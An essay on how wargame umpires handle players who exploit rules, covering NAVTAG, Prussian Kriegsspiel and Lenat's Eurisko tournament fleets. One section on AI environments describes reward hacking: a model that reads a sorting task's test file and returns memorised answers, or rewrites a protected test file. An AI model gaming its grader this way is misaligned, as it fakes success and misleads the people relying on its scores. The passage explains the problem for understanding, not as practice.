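# How wargame umpires handle players who exploit the rules, and what AI environments can learn from them

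## How a wargame is adjudicated, and what exploiting the rules means

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people command imaginary forces and their decisions change what happens next. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, examine plans and try out equipment that does not exist yet. Since nobody fires a real weapon, somebody has to decide whether a shot hits, whether a patrol finds the enemy and how long a bridge takes to build. Wargamers call this adjudication, and the person or group who does it is the umpire. In many games, though, written tables or a computer do most of the adjudication. By convention, the friendly side is Blue, the opposing side is Red, and the control staff who run the game are White.

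The rules of a wargame leave out most of what happens in a war, and some players win by using what the rules leave out or get wrong. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) is a study by the research organisation CNA and the US Naval War College of how professional wargames fail. It describes a naval officer who found such a gap in NAVTAG, a computer game of naval warfare once used for training. The officer kept his radars off and watched the clock. When the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, he knew missiles were inbound, so he turned his radars on and fired his own missiles at the incoming strike.

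The trick removed a choice that real captains have to make. A ship with its radar on can see an attack coming, but the enemy can use the radar's transmissions to find the ship. With the radar off, the ship is harder to find, but its crew may learn of an attack too late. The officer got both concealment and warning, and the warning came from something no ship carries.

The flaw probably began as a sensible way to save time. *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a Naval War College textbook, describes two basic ways to divide time in a game. A designer can use the shortest practical interval throughout, or jump the game forward to the next event that matters. Short intervals make a game slow to play. In tactical games played by hand before the Second World War, three minutes of game time often took more than thirty minutes to evaluate. Long intervals are too coarse for missile combat,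 since a missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers more than 30 kilometres in two minutes. A clock that slows down only when missiles are in the air is a reasonable compromise, as long as the players cannot see it slow down.

### One turn of a game

In one turn, for example, Red sends bombers against a Blue carrier. Red's players write a flight plan with the number of aircraft, their types and their weapons. Blue's players, in another room, decide where to station their fighters. White then checks both sets of orders against what the forces could physically do. In one kind of game that McHugh describes, the umpires check whether the side has that many aircraft available, whether the target is within their range and whether they can carry the weapons listed. If a bridge takes 16 hours to build, tanks can't cross it until then. If the rules don't mention bridges, the umpire supplies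 a realistic building time.

McHugh illustrates the next stage, adjudication, with a fighter that has come within 12 miles of a bomber. The fighter has an 80 percent chance of detecting the bomber, then a 90 percent chance of reaching a firing position, then a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. The umpire can roll dice for each step. If only the final result matters, the umpire can multiply the three probabilities (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504) and roll once for a kill at about 50 percent. The second method is faster, but when the attack fails, it doesn't show whether the fighter never saw the bomber or fired and missed, which the fighter's commander might badly want to know.

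White then tells each side only what a real commander would have learned about the outcome. McHugh counts this among the umpire's three basic duties, along with enforcing the rules and evaluating the interactions. Blue might hear a pilot's report of one bomber shot down and nothing about the rest of the formation. A messenger may need twenty minutes to get back to his command post. Both sides write their next orders based on these partial reports, and the cycle starts again.

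Players can be told too little or too much about the results of a move. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay appended to the study by Weuve and colleagues, complains that hurried umpires often tell Blue what it lost but not why, which leaves the commander guessing why his forces did badly. Rubel does not accept this as a simulation of the fog of war, because the commander's ignorance comes from the umpires' lack of time and has nothing to do with the enemy. In NAVTAG, players learned too much. The missile engagements may have been calculated well, but the length of the turn revealed information that only White should have had.

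### The same trick under three kinds of umpire

Wargamers distinguish rigid, free and semi-rigid adjudication by how much discretion the umpire has. McHugh illustrates them with a submarine commander who manoeuvres skilfully into position and fires a torpedo at a destroyer. The tables give an 80 percent chance of a hit.

Under rigid adjudication, written rules, tables, dice or software determine the outcome. If a submarine commander fires a torpedo at a destroyer, the umpire uses dice to decide whether it hits, and it misses one time in five however skilful the approach. Under free adjudication, a later Prussian response to rule-bound games, the umpire relies on expert judgement. He may be a former submariner himself, as McHugh notes, and he rules a hit because he sees the skill of the approach. Under semi-rigid adjudication, an umpire may change the result the rules give. If the dice give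 a miss, the game director can accept it or rule a hit, and might even reason that "It will make a better game if that destroyer is sunk." Replacing the rules' result in this way is called an override.

Under rigid adjudication, the NAVTAG officer would succeed every time. The rules permit a ship to switch on its radars in any turn, and the software calculates the interceptions without checking why the radars came on when they did. The exploit would keep working until somebody rewrote the program, perhaps to hide the length of the turn from the players.

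A free umpire with experience at sea has a better chance of stopping the player. If a silent ship turns on its radars just after the enemy launches, for the third time in an afternoon, the umpire can ask the captain what he had detected. If he has no good answer, the umpire can rule that the radars came on too late. But the umpire has to notice the pattern. The first time it happens, it looks like good instinct, and an umpire who rewards a clever torpedo attack might well reward this too.

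The semi-rigid umpire could keep the computer's figures for the interceptions but make the radars wait until the ship had a real cue, such as a lookout's sighting. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, has published a hybrid design in which referees could accept, modify or ignore whatever the system calculated. But Weuve and colleagues list undocumented "hand waving" by controllers among the ways a game fails. Without a record, analysts cannot tell whether the controller allowed unrealistic play or prevented realistic play.

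Sources differ on which method is quicker. McHugh calls free umpiring quick and simple when experienced people are available, and rigid umpiring by hand slow and tedious. In *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, Turnitsa (2016) says instead that rigid systems are fast if they receive their inputs promptly, while free adjudication takes a great deal of the referees' time and leaves room for their opinions and biases. Advances in computing over the fifty years between the two sources probably explain most of the disagreement. Turnitsa also warns that semi-rigid adjudication keeps the delays of the free method and adds new ones, because the staff must feed data into a system as well as think about the result.

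Besides these three methods, *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of teaching slides from the UK Defence Academy, lists panels of military judges, the most senior officer present, consensus and voting. In a matrix game, a format invented by Chris Engle, players argue aloud for why their action should succeed, opponents argue against it, and the umpire turns the arguments into a probability and rolls dice. The NAVTAG trick would work badly in a matrix game because the officer would have to give a reason for switching on his radars at that moment, and a real captain could not say that the turns had become shorter.

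### What the officer broke

Whether the officer did anything wrong depends on which kind of rules we mean. Weuve and colleagues borrow three levels of rules from *Rules of Play* (2004), a game design textbook by Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman. Operational rules are the rules as written, which players need in order to play. Underlying rules, which the study calls "constituative", are the formal structure beneath the written rules. Implicit rules cover etiquette and good sportsmanship.

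Noughts and crosses has all three kinds of rule. Under its operational rules, players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. Its underlying rules are more abstract, and another game can share them. In 3-to-15, players take turns claiming numbers from one to nine, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the nine numbers are arranged in a magic square, every winning trio is a row, column or diagonal, so the two games have the same underlying rules. One implicit rule, which doesn't need to be written down, is that a losing player may not put off defeat by refusing to take his turn.

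The NAVTAG officer obeyed the operational rules to the letter, but he had discovered that, in the underlying rules, a short turn meant missiles. If he broke any rule, it was the implicit one that a player should act on what a captain would know and disregard what he knows only from sitting at a computer. Weuve and colleagues say that many players, and even some designers, confuse the operational rules with the underlying ones. A designer who does so may check that every instruction to the players is fair and still miss that the length of a turn gives them information.

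The study takes five types of player from the same textbook. A standard player accepts the limits of the game and has no great stake in it. A dedicated player is the same but more zealous, and will tolerate far more complicated games. An unsportsmanlike player wants to win so much that they violate implicit rules, but they keep to the written ones. A cheater breaks the written rules too, but in secret, which shows a kind of respect for the rules' authority. A spoilsport refuses to acknowledge the game at all and does not mind wrecking it for everyone else.

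People move between these types, sometimes within one game. Players who are bored or feel that their choices make no difference are apt to get into mischief. Weuve and colleagues say outright cheating is rare in professional military games, and Rubel thinks deliberate sabotage is rarer still, though he adds "I hope". The study presents the NAVTAG trick as a "degenerative strategy", meaning a way of playing that wins every time, usually through a flaw in the design. Dedicated and unsportsmanlike players may both use one. An umpire who looks only for players acting in bad faith will therefore miss many exploits, because some come from the keenest players, who have played often enough to notice how the machine behaves.

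### Surprise, artefact or cheating

When a result looks wrong, an umpire has to decide among three explanations that call for different responses. The player may have made a sound move that nobody expected. The result may be a simulation artefact, which occurs in the model but would not occur in the reality it represents. Or the player may have cheated.

Wargames have human players because they can produce sound surprises. An umpire can easily reject these as improbable, but improbability alone is poor evidence that a result is false. Admiral Chester Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1960 that its games had rehearsed the war with Japan so thoroughly that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. An umpire in the 1930s might well have told a student who proposed such attacks that no air force would do that. McHugh, who reports Nimitz's remark, also raises the case of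 the Ludendorff bridge at Remagen, which American troops captured intact in March 1945, though neither side had planned for a permanent bridge across the Rhine to survive. McHugh asks how the director and players of a wargame would have reacted if a roll of the dice had produced that outcome.

Artefacts can be just as hard to see, because they often look like ordinary results. Rubel recalls a large game for war college students in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their outcomes. After much digging, the staff found that their computer model, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night. That part of the program was written before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and no update had corrected it. Rubel does not suggest that anyone exploited the error. But if a Red player had noticed that Blue's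 aircraft did little harm after dark and moved his forces only then, he would have seemed to be using good tactics based on careful study of his enemy.

Cheating is the simplest of the three to define because the player has to break a rule, for example by reading the other side's orders or moving a ship farther than its speed allows. The umpire must still distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. Goonhammer, a website for hobby players, suggests that organisers of tournaments for the miniatures game Warhammer 40,000 can learn little from one misplay, but that a pattern of mistakes begins to indicate intent, or at least wilful negligence. Mouat lists "wizard wheezes", British slang for ingenious schemes, alongside mistakes and speed among the things that make adjudication difficult.

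A useful test for an artefact is whether the move would work outside the game for the same reason it worked inside. The NAVTAG trick fails because real missiles do not alter the ship's clock. Applying the test requires knowing the player's reason, which the game's log may not contain. Two officers could switch on their radars in the same second, one because he had worked out when Red was likely to attack and the other because the turns had shortened, and the computer would record identical moves. OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, background reading for a 2020 wargaming course in Canberra, warns that a replay of the game is rarely enough for analysis because it lacks the reasoning behind the players' moves. Stephen Downes-Martin, a contributor to *Wargame Pathologies*, says that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody collects it immediately.

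Once an umpire has found an artefact, it is awkward to rewind the game to the disputed ruling and play on from there. OpAnalytics lists several obstacles: computer systems may not allow the clock to run back, the players' time is usually fully booked, and players cannot forget what they saw the first time. The last of these would be decisive for the NAVTAG officer, because even if the game were rewound to the moment before the launch, he would know about the missiles without looking at the clock.

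### What the game is for

The same exploit can be harmful, useful or fair, depending on why people are playing. McHugh divides wargames into educational ones, which give commanders experience of making decisions, and analytical ones, which give them information for future decisions. Competition is a third purpose, more common among hobby players.

NAVTAG was for training, so the exploit harms the officer who uses it. He practises waiting for a warning from the clock that he will never get at sea. He may become less ready for real combat even as his score improves. An instructor who notices this could still teach from it by asking the class how they would have known about the missiles without the clock.

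In a research game, a player who exploits the rules misleads whoever reads the report. If analysts had used NAVTAG to compare radar policies, this officer's results would have made keeping the radars off look much safer than it is. Umpires also have less freedom in research games. Sinking a destroyer to make a better game is defensible in a classroom, where the point is to give the students something to react to, but the same override would corrupt the data in a study of torpedoes. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, accordingly pairs analytical games with rigid rules that need no arbitration, and educational games with rigid or semi-rigid rules and somebody to arbitrate. Doing without an umpire protects the analyst from the umpire's whims, but it also removes the person best placed to notice a player watching the clock.

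In competitive games, exploiting the rules can be legitimate. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes two-player games in which both players can see the whole board and check that the other applies the rules correctly. Rigid rules keep out subjective judgement, which makes the contest fair. If both players can see the clock, using it is skill, and an umpire who banned the tactic mid-match would be acting improperly. The organisers can change the rule before the next tournament.

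Professional games mostly try to avoid this spirit, and few of them name a winner. One reason McHugh gives is that the end of a game is artificial. A fleet that has fired all its missiles when the director stops play may appear to have won, even though it would have been defenceless if the game had lasted another day. A player who knows the finishing time can plan to use up the missiles by then.

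### The same gap in AI

AI developers also train and test models in artificial settings with rules and scores, which they call environments. An environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use, a simulated world if the task needs one, and a method of scoring. The grader assigns the score, and may be a suite of automatic tests, a human or another AI model. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts tasks many times and the training process adjusts it to make whatever scored well more likely.

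Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers. The grader runs the function on five lists and compares the results with stored answers. A model that can open the test file may write a function that recognises those five lists and returns the stored answers. This function gets full marks but cannot sort any other list. Scoring well by the letter of a task while defeating its purpose is called specification exploitation. Researchers also call it specification gaming or, when it happens in training, reward hacking, and they now measure how often leading models do it.

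The three levels of rules apply fairly directly here. The written rule is to pass the tests, the underlying rule is that the tests compare the function's output with five stored answers, and the implicit rule is that the function should sort. Like the officer with his radars, the function satisfies the written rule by exploiting a regularity in the underlying one. The test suite acts as a rigid umpire and scores the function. A human or a second model that reads the code is closer to a free umpire, and might catch the trick or might miss it because the code is tidy.

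The umpire's three explanations have counterparts too. A correct sorting method that no programmer had thought of would be a sound surprise. The five memorised answers are an artefact, since their score means nothing outside the environment. If the model rewrote a test file that the instructions said not to change, that would correspond to cheating. In training, the score also changes the model, much as a few months of NAVTAG might change how an officer uses his radar switch.

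## Prussian Kriegsspiel: from dice tables to the umpire's judgement

The argument between rigid and free adjudication began in the Prussian army. Its officers adopted a wargame with dice and loss tables in the 1820s, and by the 1870s some officers wanted to drop the dice and tables. English-speaking wargamers still call the Prussian game Kriegsspiel, the German word for wargame.

### The game of 1824

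Georg Leopold von Reisswitz devised the first version of Kriegsspiel, which the army took up in 1812 under King Frederick William III's sponsorship. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes two teams of officers in separate rooms, each giving an umpire written directions every turn. The umpire, usually a senior officer, could forbid unrealistic moves, so he had some discretion from the beginning. In 1824 Reisswitz's son Georg Heinrich, a lieutenant in the Guard Artillery, replaced his father's board of terrain squares with a map and added dice and tables for resolving combat.

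Before play, the umpire gave both teams a written account of the general situation and told each team privately about its own situation. The teams then wrote their orders. Lead blocks, red for one side and blue for the other, stood for the troops on a map drawn at about eight inches to the mile. According to McHugh, each move represented two minutes, though the umpire could run several moves together. Fresh infantry on a good road marched 80 yards a minute, according to a later Prussian figure. At that rate, a battalion would cover 160 yards in one move, less than three-quarters of an inch on the map. An hour of fighting would take thirty moves.

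The umpire put on the map only the troops the enemy could see. The rules accounted for the time a message took to arrive. When two forces fought, the umpire rolled dice and looked up the result in a table, which covered the type and number of troops, the range and the terrain. He then replaced the damaged unit's block with one of lower value.

General Karl von Müffling, chief of the general staff, watched a demonstration of the game in 1824. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), a page by a conflict-simulation group in Würzburg, has him exclaim, "This is not a game, it is a school for war!" Within weeks he had obtained a royal order for every regiment to buy a set and play regularly in winter. In a letter that McHugh quotes, Müffling promised that anyone who understood the art of war could command in the game, even if he had never seen it played. This was possible because the umpire applied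 the rules for the players. Players who never handled the tables would also have had less chance to learn where the tables were wrong.

### Three platoons against two

Jakob Meckel, a lieutenant who taught at the war school in Hanover and later became a general, described the best-documented fault in the tables. In his 1873 example, three red infantry platoons attack two blue ones. Blue holds a good defensive position, and Red has to cross an open field under fire.

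Suppose each platoon has 60 men, so Red starts with 180 against Blue's 120. If Red loses a third of its men on the way across, it arrives with 120, the same number as Blue. Schuurman explains that under the traditional rules, equal numbers gave Red a good chance of taking the position. Meckel thought this absurd, since the attackers' morale would suffer long before they had lost a third of their men. The problem was that the rules settled the whole attack with a single calculation, which counted the men who reached the trench but ignored what had happened to them on the way.

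Meckel proposed breaking the attack into rounds. After each round, the umpire would consider the troops' physical condition and morale and choose which column of the table to use for the next throw. As losses mounted, he could lower Red's chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest".

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose Red's chance of a favourable throw is one in two on the "medium" column, one in three on the next column down and one in six on the lowest, and Red needs a favourable throw in each of three rounds. If Red starts on "medium" and the umpire lowers the column each round, the attack succeeds once in 36 attempts (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/6), whereas a single throw on "medium" would have succeeded half the time. A more indulgent umpire who kept Red on "medium" throughout would let the attack succeed once in eight attempts, more than four times as often,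 using the same table and dice.

### The complaints of the 1870s

Meckel also complained that working out losses in detail slowed the game without making the results much more realistic. He thought the rules hindered umpires who wanted to pass on their own understanding of war, which made the job unattractive. In his view, many umpires were uninterested or incapable, and play became even more mechanical under them.

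Captain Franz von Zychlinski's history of the 24th Infantry Regiment records that its commander stored the regiment's Kriegsspiel set as a precious gift and valued it almost as much as the regimental flag. The regiment stopped playing after one game ended in a drunken brawl. By 1846 officers could no longer obtain the Reisswitz game. As players staged larger battles, authors added rules to cover new situations, and then other authors tried to simplify them. Julius von Verdy du Vernois hoped his own game, published in 1876, would appeal to comrades whom the tables and rules had put off.

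Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 made the tables harder to defend. McHugh notes that the loss rates of 1824 seem to have come from theory, whereas officers could now compare them with what they had seen. Three leading writers on the game were at the battle of Königgrätz in 1866, according to *Kriegsspieler of the Month* (2022). Wilhelm von Tschischwitz, who had published a simplified set of rules, commanded a company there, Meckel was a second lieutenant, and Verdy served on the staff of the Second Army. The wars also increased interest in the game. A bibliography that Schuurman uses lists no German publications on wargames in the 1850s, 11 in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s.

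Meckel's rounds dealt with the false results but probably slowed the game further. Schuurman doubts that an umpire who assessed the troops and consulted a table several times in one attack could finish sooner than one who did so once.

### Verdy removes the tables

Verdy had been head of intelligence on the Prussian general staff during the war with France. His solution was to drop the dice, the tables and almost all the rules. He took the idea from staff rides, exercises in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops. On a staff ride the umpire decided the result of a battle as he saw fit, but had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. Verdy saw that the same method would work indoors on a map.

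In his game, one team stood at the umpire's map and explained its plans while the other studied a larger map in the next room. Then they changed places. The umpire worked out where the two sides would meet, decided the losses, and told each team what it could now see. The few figures he used included the infantry's 80 yards a minute, the cavalry's 235 at a trot, and the 200 yards that a battalion took up. He could reduce the speeds for tired men or bad roads. If the three red platoons set off across their field, he could simply rule that the attack had collapsed halfway, as long as he could explain why.

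Verdy du Vernois's book is mostly a single imaginary game, set around Leipzig. A small eastern force of two infantry battalions, two cavalry squadrons and an artillery battery must protect its division's flank and reconnoitre the enemy-held town of Zwenkau. Verdy describes each move and each umpire decision, then comments on what the commanders should have done. A new umpire could therefore study how an experienced officer reasoned, although he had no formula to copy. A French translation, *Essai de simplification du jeu de guerre*, came out in Brussels in 1877, with a subtitle advertising operations without tables or dice.

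Verdy's method was older than his book. He said that his own wargame club had made similar changes nearly twenty years earlier. Thilo von Trotha, who also wrote wargame rules, said in a review that Verdy's game essentially matched what players of the older game already did. Meckel doubted that anyone in the German army had ever followed the rules strictly, and wrote of players "emancipating themselves from the rules". For years, senior officers had apparently ignored rules they disliked, and Verdy gave them a respectable way to do so.

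### Whose judgement?

Major C. W. Raymond of the US Army made a strong case for written rules in a book that the army's Artillery School published in 1881. He argued that after a few exercises, an umpire who thinks he is judging each case afresh is really following rules of his own. Armies therefore had to choose between rules that many people had studied and criticised and rules that one man had improvised, which players could not examine in advance and the next umpire would change.

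Rules also made fewer demands on the umpire. Raymond thought that Berlin might have staff officers whose superior experience everyone accepted, but that American garrisons seldom did. German authors made a similar distinction within their own army, writing that free games suited the general staff, while regimental officers might do better with rigid ones. Rigid games also let an officer check a bad result against the table. This mattered for fairness because, Schuurman reports, by the later nineteenth century a wargame could ruin an officer's career almost as a real war could.

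Dice tables also contain somebody's judgement. In *Strategos*, an American game of 1880, Lieutenant Charles Totten gave veteran troops odds of 4 to 1 against new ones (an 80 percent chance of winning), while noting that Julius Caesar's estimate had been 2 to 1 (67 percent). Wargame Developments, a British society of hobby wargamers, uses this point in its handbook to defend free play, asking why players should trust the whims of a distant rule writer over those of an umpire in the room who can look at the particular situation. The society admits that most hobbyists disagree, because they want games that other groups can repeat.

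The Prussians also had reason to prefer judgement because their army was adopting mission tactics, under which a commander tells his subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. Verdy wrote that in war it is never clear whether to follow a rule or its exception. An officer learning to recognise the exceptions needed an umpire who could recognise them too, because a fixed table would have given the standard result each time.

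Judgement can still be checked. Hanley (2017) argues in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that analysts can treat an expert rather like an instrument, using his predictions as data and investigating his reliability. Verdy's umpires had to give reasons, which let players challenge a bad decision. But an umpire can give persuasive reasons for a wrong decision, and measuring how often he was wrong would have required a record of his rulings and something to compare them with.

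Raymond was probably right that free umpires follow rules of their own. But this does not solve the problem of the red platoons, because officers could have studied and criticised the old table for decades and it would still have had no entry for morale. His argument better supports writing down the rules that good umpires already use, so that other people can correct them.

### Tables as an aid to the umpire

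Schuurman reports that most later German wargames followed Verdy's free method and that other armies adopted it too, but some games still used tables. In 1875, a year before Verdy's book, Meckel had proposed freeing the umpire from some of the rules but keeping the tables for the effects of fire. In 1877, Captain Naumann tried to speed up the rigid game by starting from a standard loss, based on experience, and multiplying it by a factor that depended on the circumstances. German officers came to use free or semi-rigid methods for large battles, while some games with companies and battalions stayed rigid. McHugh adds that the small rigid games gave umpires information that helped them judge the large ones.

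The main American attempt at a rigid game was *American Kriegsspiel*, which Major William Livermore published in 1879 and based most closely on Naumann's game. Livermore believed that free umpiring worked in Germany because so many officers there had experience of both war and wargames. He tried to write rules for every conceivable situation, and thought them specific enough for players to manage without an umpire. To save paperwork, players turned a unit's block to show its losses, in steps of two-tenths of its strength. They used a board with rows of holes to calculate losses and track time.

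Livermore's game was still too difficult. Captain Farrand Sayre, who taught wargaming at the Army Staff College, considered it the best of its class but said that only a mathematician could use it readily. He thought learning it took about as much work as learning to speak a foreign language. Livermore's original rules had hardly needed an umpire, but in the second edition, of 1898, he and Major Hugh Brown told umpires to use the tables only when they needed them. They forbade umpires to make every calculation, because the tables were there to speed up the game.

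Sayre preferred the free game, and said of his fellow Americans that "we have less patience than the Germans". Yet an appendix to his 1908 book recommended practising with tables of fire effect. Many officers overestimated the effect of firearms because they had watched target practice, where no one returns fire. Umpires could use the tables to correct their estimates beforehand, then run the game without the tables.

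The US Naval War College, where a cell of experts now adjudicates games, took up wargaming in the same period. William McCarty Little, a retired naval lieutenant, lectured there in 1886 on a British game of combat between two ships. He joined the staff the next year and gave six more lectures, and games soon became a large part of the course. By Sayre's time, players drew their movements on sheets of transparent celluloid so that the umpires could lay one side's sheet over the other's and see at once where the fleets would meet. When the army's Coast Artillery School designed a game in 1912, it adapted data from the College's games to decide how many hits would destroy each type of ship. This suggests that the College measured damage by fixed values, although it doesn't show how freely its umpires departed from them.

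### Did players exploit the tables?

The clearest complaint about winning through the rules concerns games older than the Prussian one. In the 1780s and 1790s, German authors published elaborate forms of chess with military pieces. Georg Venturini's had a board of 3,600 squares and rules for supplying the troops. McHugh says that success in such games depended more on knowing the rules than on knowing war, and an 1883 American military journal dismissed Venturini's game as "a series of tricks".

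The younger Reisswitz tried to remove the motive for such play. He said the winner was the player who carried out his plan best, by the simplest and most natural means, even if he lost more pieces than his opponent. Officers' clubs still competed for rankings, and in 1844 the top place went to the Magdeburg club of Helmuth von Moltke, the future chief of the general staff.

A red player who knew that only the numbers at the trench counted could have exploited the rules by sending his platoons across the open field. Meckel, however, worried about the young officer who believed the result, who would learn "a world of illusions" from the game and lose heart in real combat. Neither Schuurman's account of the complaints nor McHugh's account of the change to free play includes an officer who deliberately set out to beat the tables. In both accounts, officers who departed from the rules mostly did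 so because they found the rules slow or unrealistic and wanted a better exercise.

There is therefore little evidence that exploitation drove the change. Tedium, false results and the army's new regard for initiative explain most of it. The sources don't mention players trying to exploit the rules, but some may have tried. Since 1812 the umpire had been able to forbid unrealistic moves, and if he stopped a player from taking advantage of the tables, he had no particular reason to write it down.

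## Eurisko: a program that won a fleet tournament through loopholes

In July 1981, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, set out to exploit the rules of a wargame he had never played, and he later published a description of how he did it. He entered a tournament with a fleet he had designed using Eurisko, his program for discovering heuristics, or rules of thumb. He won, and most of his opponents surrendered within minutes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a very different fleet.

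The game was Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction wargame from the Illinois publisher Game Designers' Workshop. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of starships, and more than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and limits. Thicker armour protected a ship but made it less agile, and a more powerful engine needed more fuel. The fleets then fought in pairs through six knockout rounds. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, calls most of the battles tactically trivial, because the designs of the two fleets decided them.

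### Searching for a fleet

A ship had about 50 features to set, many with around ten possible values, so one ship had something like 10⁵⁰ possible designs. A fleet could have up to 100 ships. Nobody could try every design, and Lenat thought random sampling was unlikely to work either. He typed in 146 concepts, from "weapon" and "damage" to "meson gun", which together described the rules, and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, threw out versions that broke the rules, and simulated battles between the rest. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes.

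After a battle, Eurisko compared the two fleets and drafted several general rules, any of which would have picked the winner. If the winning fleet had more ships and thicker armour, for example, either difference might explain the result. Eurisko first checked both explanations against earlier battles. If both fit, it built new fleets that followed one rule and violated the other, and simulated more battles. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the competing rules at a lower rating and tried a very different design.

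The changes were random at first, but the rules that emerged soon guided them. Eurisko rated each type of weapon from 0 to 1,000 for usefulness, and energy guns started at 500. Their rating fell to 100 after dozens of simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make them harmless. The most general lesson was that the best choice was usually close to an extreme, but not at it. Eurisko's main type of ship had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and the final fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100.

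Lenat left the program running overnight on one or more Xerox computers. Each morning he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. His 1983 paper gives a total of 1,300 hours of computing. His earlier paper, *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), gives about 500 hours, which probably covers only the first tournament. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), by the journalist Johnson, reports about 10,000 simulated battles before the first win, which would average three minutes each over 500 hours.

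Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as valuable, while he identified the rest and removed mistakes that would have wasted much time. The percentages are his impression, since he did not compare his results with an unsupervised run.

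Fighters normally travelled to a battle aboard a carrier, but Eurisko designed fighters that carried just enough equipment to make the journey alone, then jettisoned it. In a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), Lenat says that the program found this design more or less by accident and underrated it, and that he had to notice that it was powerful.

### Ninety-six ships against twenty

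Most of the other entrants brought about 20 large, agile ships with light armour. Each had one enormous gun, capable of destroying a ship with a single shot, and many smaller energy weapons. Of Eurisko's 96 ships, 75 were of a single type, which was slow and heavily armoured and relied on large numbers of small missiles. Experienced players jeered at this fleet because it had almost no big guns. Lenat describes a typical battle between the two kinds of fleet as follows:

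| Exchanges of fire | Conventional ships left | Eurisko ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

A fifth exchange destroyed the last conventional ship. In the first exchange, Eurisko lost three times as many ships as its opponent, but only 16 percent of its fleet. The opponent lost 25 percent, so its next volley was a quarter weaker. A gun that can destroy a large ship is also partly wasted on a smaller one, because it still destroys only one ship.

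In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion on a forum for Traveller players, Pete attributes the result to Lanchester's law, a simple mathematical model of combat. In this model, a fleet's strength is the square of its number of ships, multiplied by the rate at which each ship sinks enemies. Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships, and the square of 4.8 is about 23, so each conventional ship had to be 23 times as deadly to make the fight even. In Lenat's figures for the first exchange, each conventional ship sank 0.75 ships and each Eurisko ship sank about 0.05. The conventional ships were only about 14 times as deadly, so they lost.

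Winning by numbers in this way could also work outside the game for the same reason, so it is hardly a trick. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. However, losses mattered less in the tournament than they would in a war, because the organisers restored the winner's whole fleet before the next battle. Without that rule, Eurisko would have entered its second battle with 46 ships. In Lanchester's model, its strength would have been 46², or about 2,100, against about 5,800 for a fresh conventional fleet, so it would have lost.

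The battle in the table may never have been fought to the end at the tournament. Lenat says that this was the most common pattern there, but he also says that his first opponent resigned after one exchange of fire and his second without firing a shot. Later opponents gave up in the first or second exchange. But Johnson reports that the first battle lasted four rounds and left Eurisko with 46 ships. The table's later figures are slightly odd, because 11 conventional ships could sink 24 opponents in two exchanges only if some of them sank more than one per exchange. Lenat may have been describing how such battles went in his simulations.

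### Loopholes in the rules

Other features of the fleet depended on details of the rules that had no sensible counterpart in a real battle. Lenat's clearest example is crew size. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the crew shrank to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, and the ship fought as well as before. With 99 or even 100 people aboard, the same hit would have left only 10.

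This is purely a simulation artefact, because no weapon would kill one person in a crew of 101 but ninety in a crew of 100. The designers probably wanted to save players some arithmetic, much as the NAVTAG computer's variable turns saved time.

It is less clear whether the 1981 fleet used the crew trick. *HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues, 1995), an exchange between Traveller players, reproduces a listing of the winning fleet. The main type of ship has a crew of 131, and no type is listed with a crew of 101, although the figure for one type is missing. Eurisko may have used the trick in a design that Lenat never entered, or in the 1982 fleet.

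The listing does show another oddity that Lenat mentions, which is that most of the ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat. One of the players in the 1995 exchange suggests that such weapons served as armour. When a shot hit a ship's weapons, the rules let the defender choose which weapon of that kind to lose, which a real target could not do, and the defender would give up the worst.

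The fleet also relied on drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship could discard. The tournament required each squadron to be able to make an interstellar jump of a certain distance. Eurisko's ships could do this with their drop tanks, but none could leave again without them. Another player in the exchange that Munn and colleagues collected points out that an enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of power. This weakness didn't matter in the tournament because it ended with the battle, and the empty magazines of McHugh's victorious fleet didn't matter for the same reason.

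The most powerful loophole involved a lifeboat. In one simulated battle, this tiny, extremely agile ship was the only survivor of an otherwise bad fleet, and the enemy fired at it round after round without hitting it. Eurisko turned this accident into a rule that every fleet should include such a ship. It then searched for something that could destroy one, in case an opponent had the same idea. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the best available guidance computer and one huge accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim.

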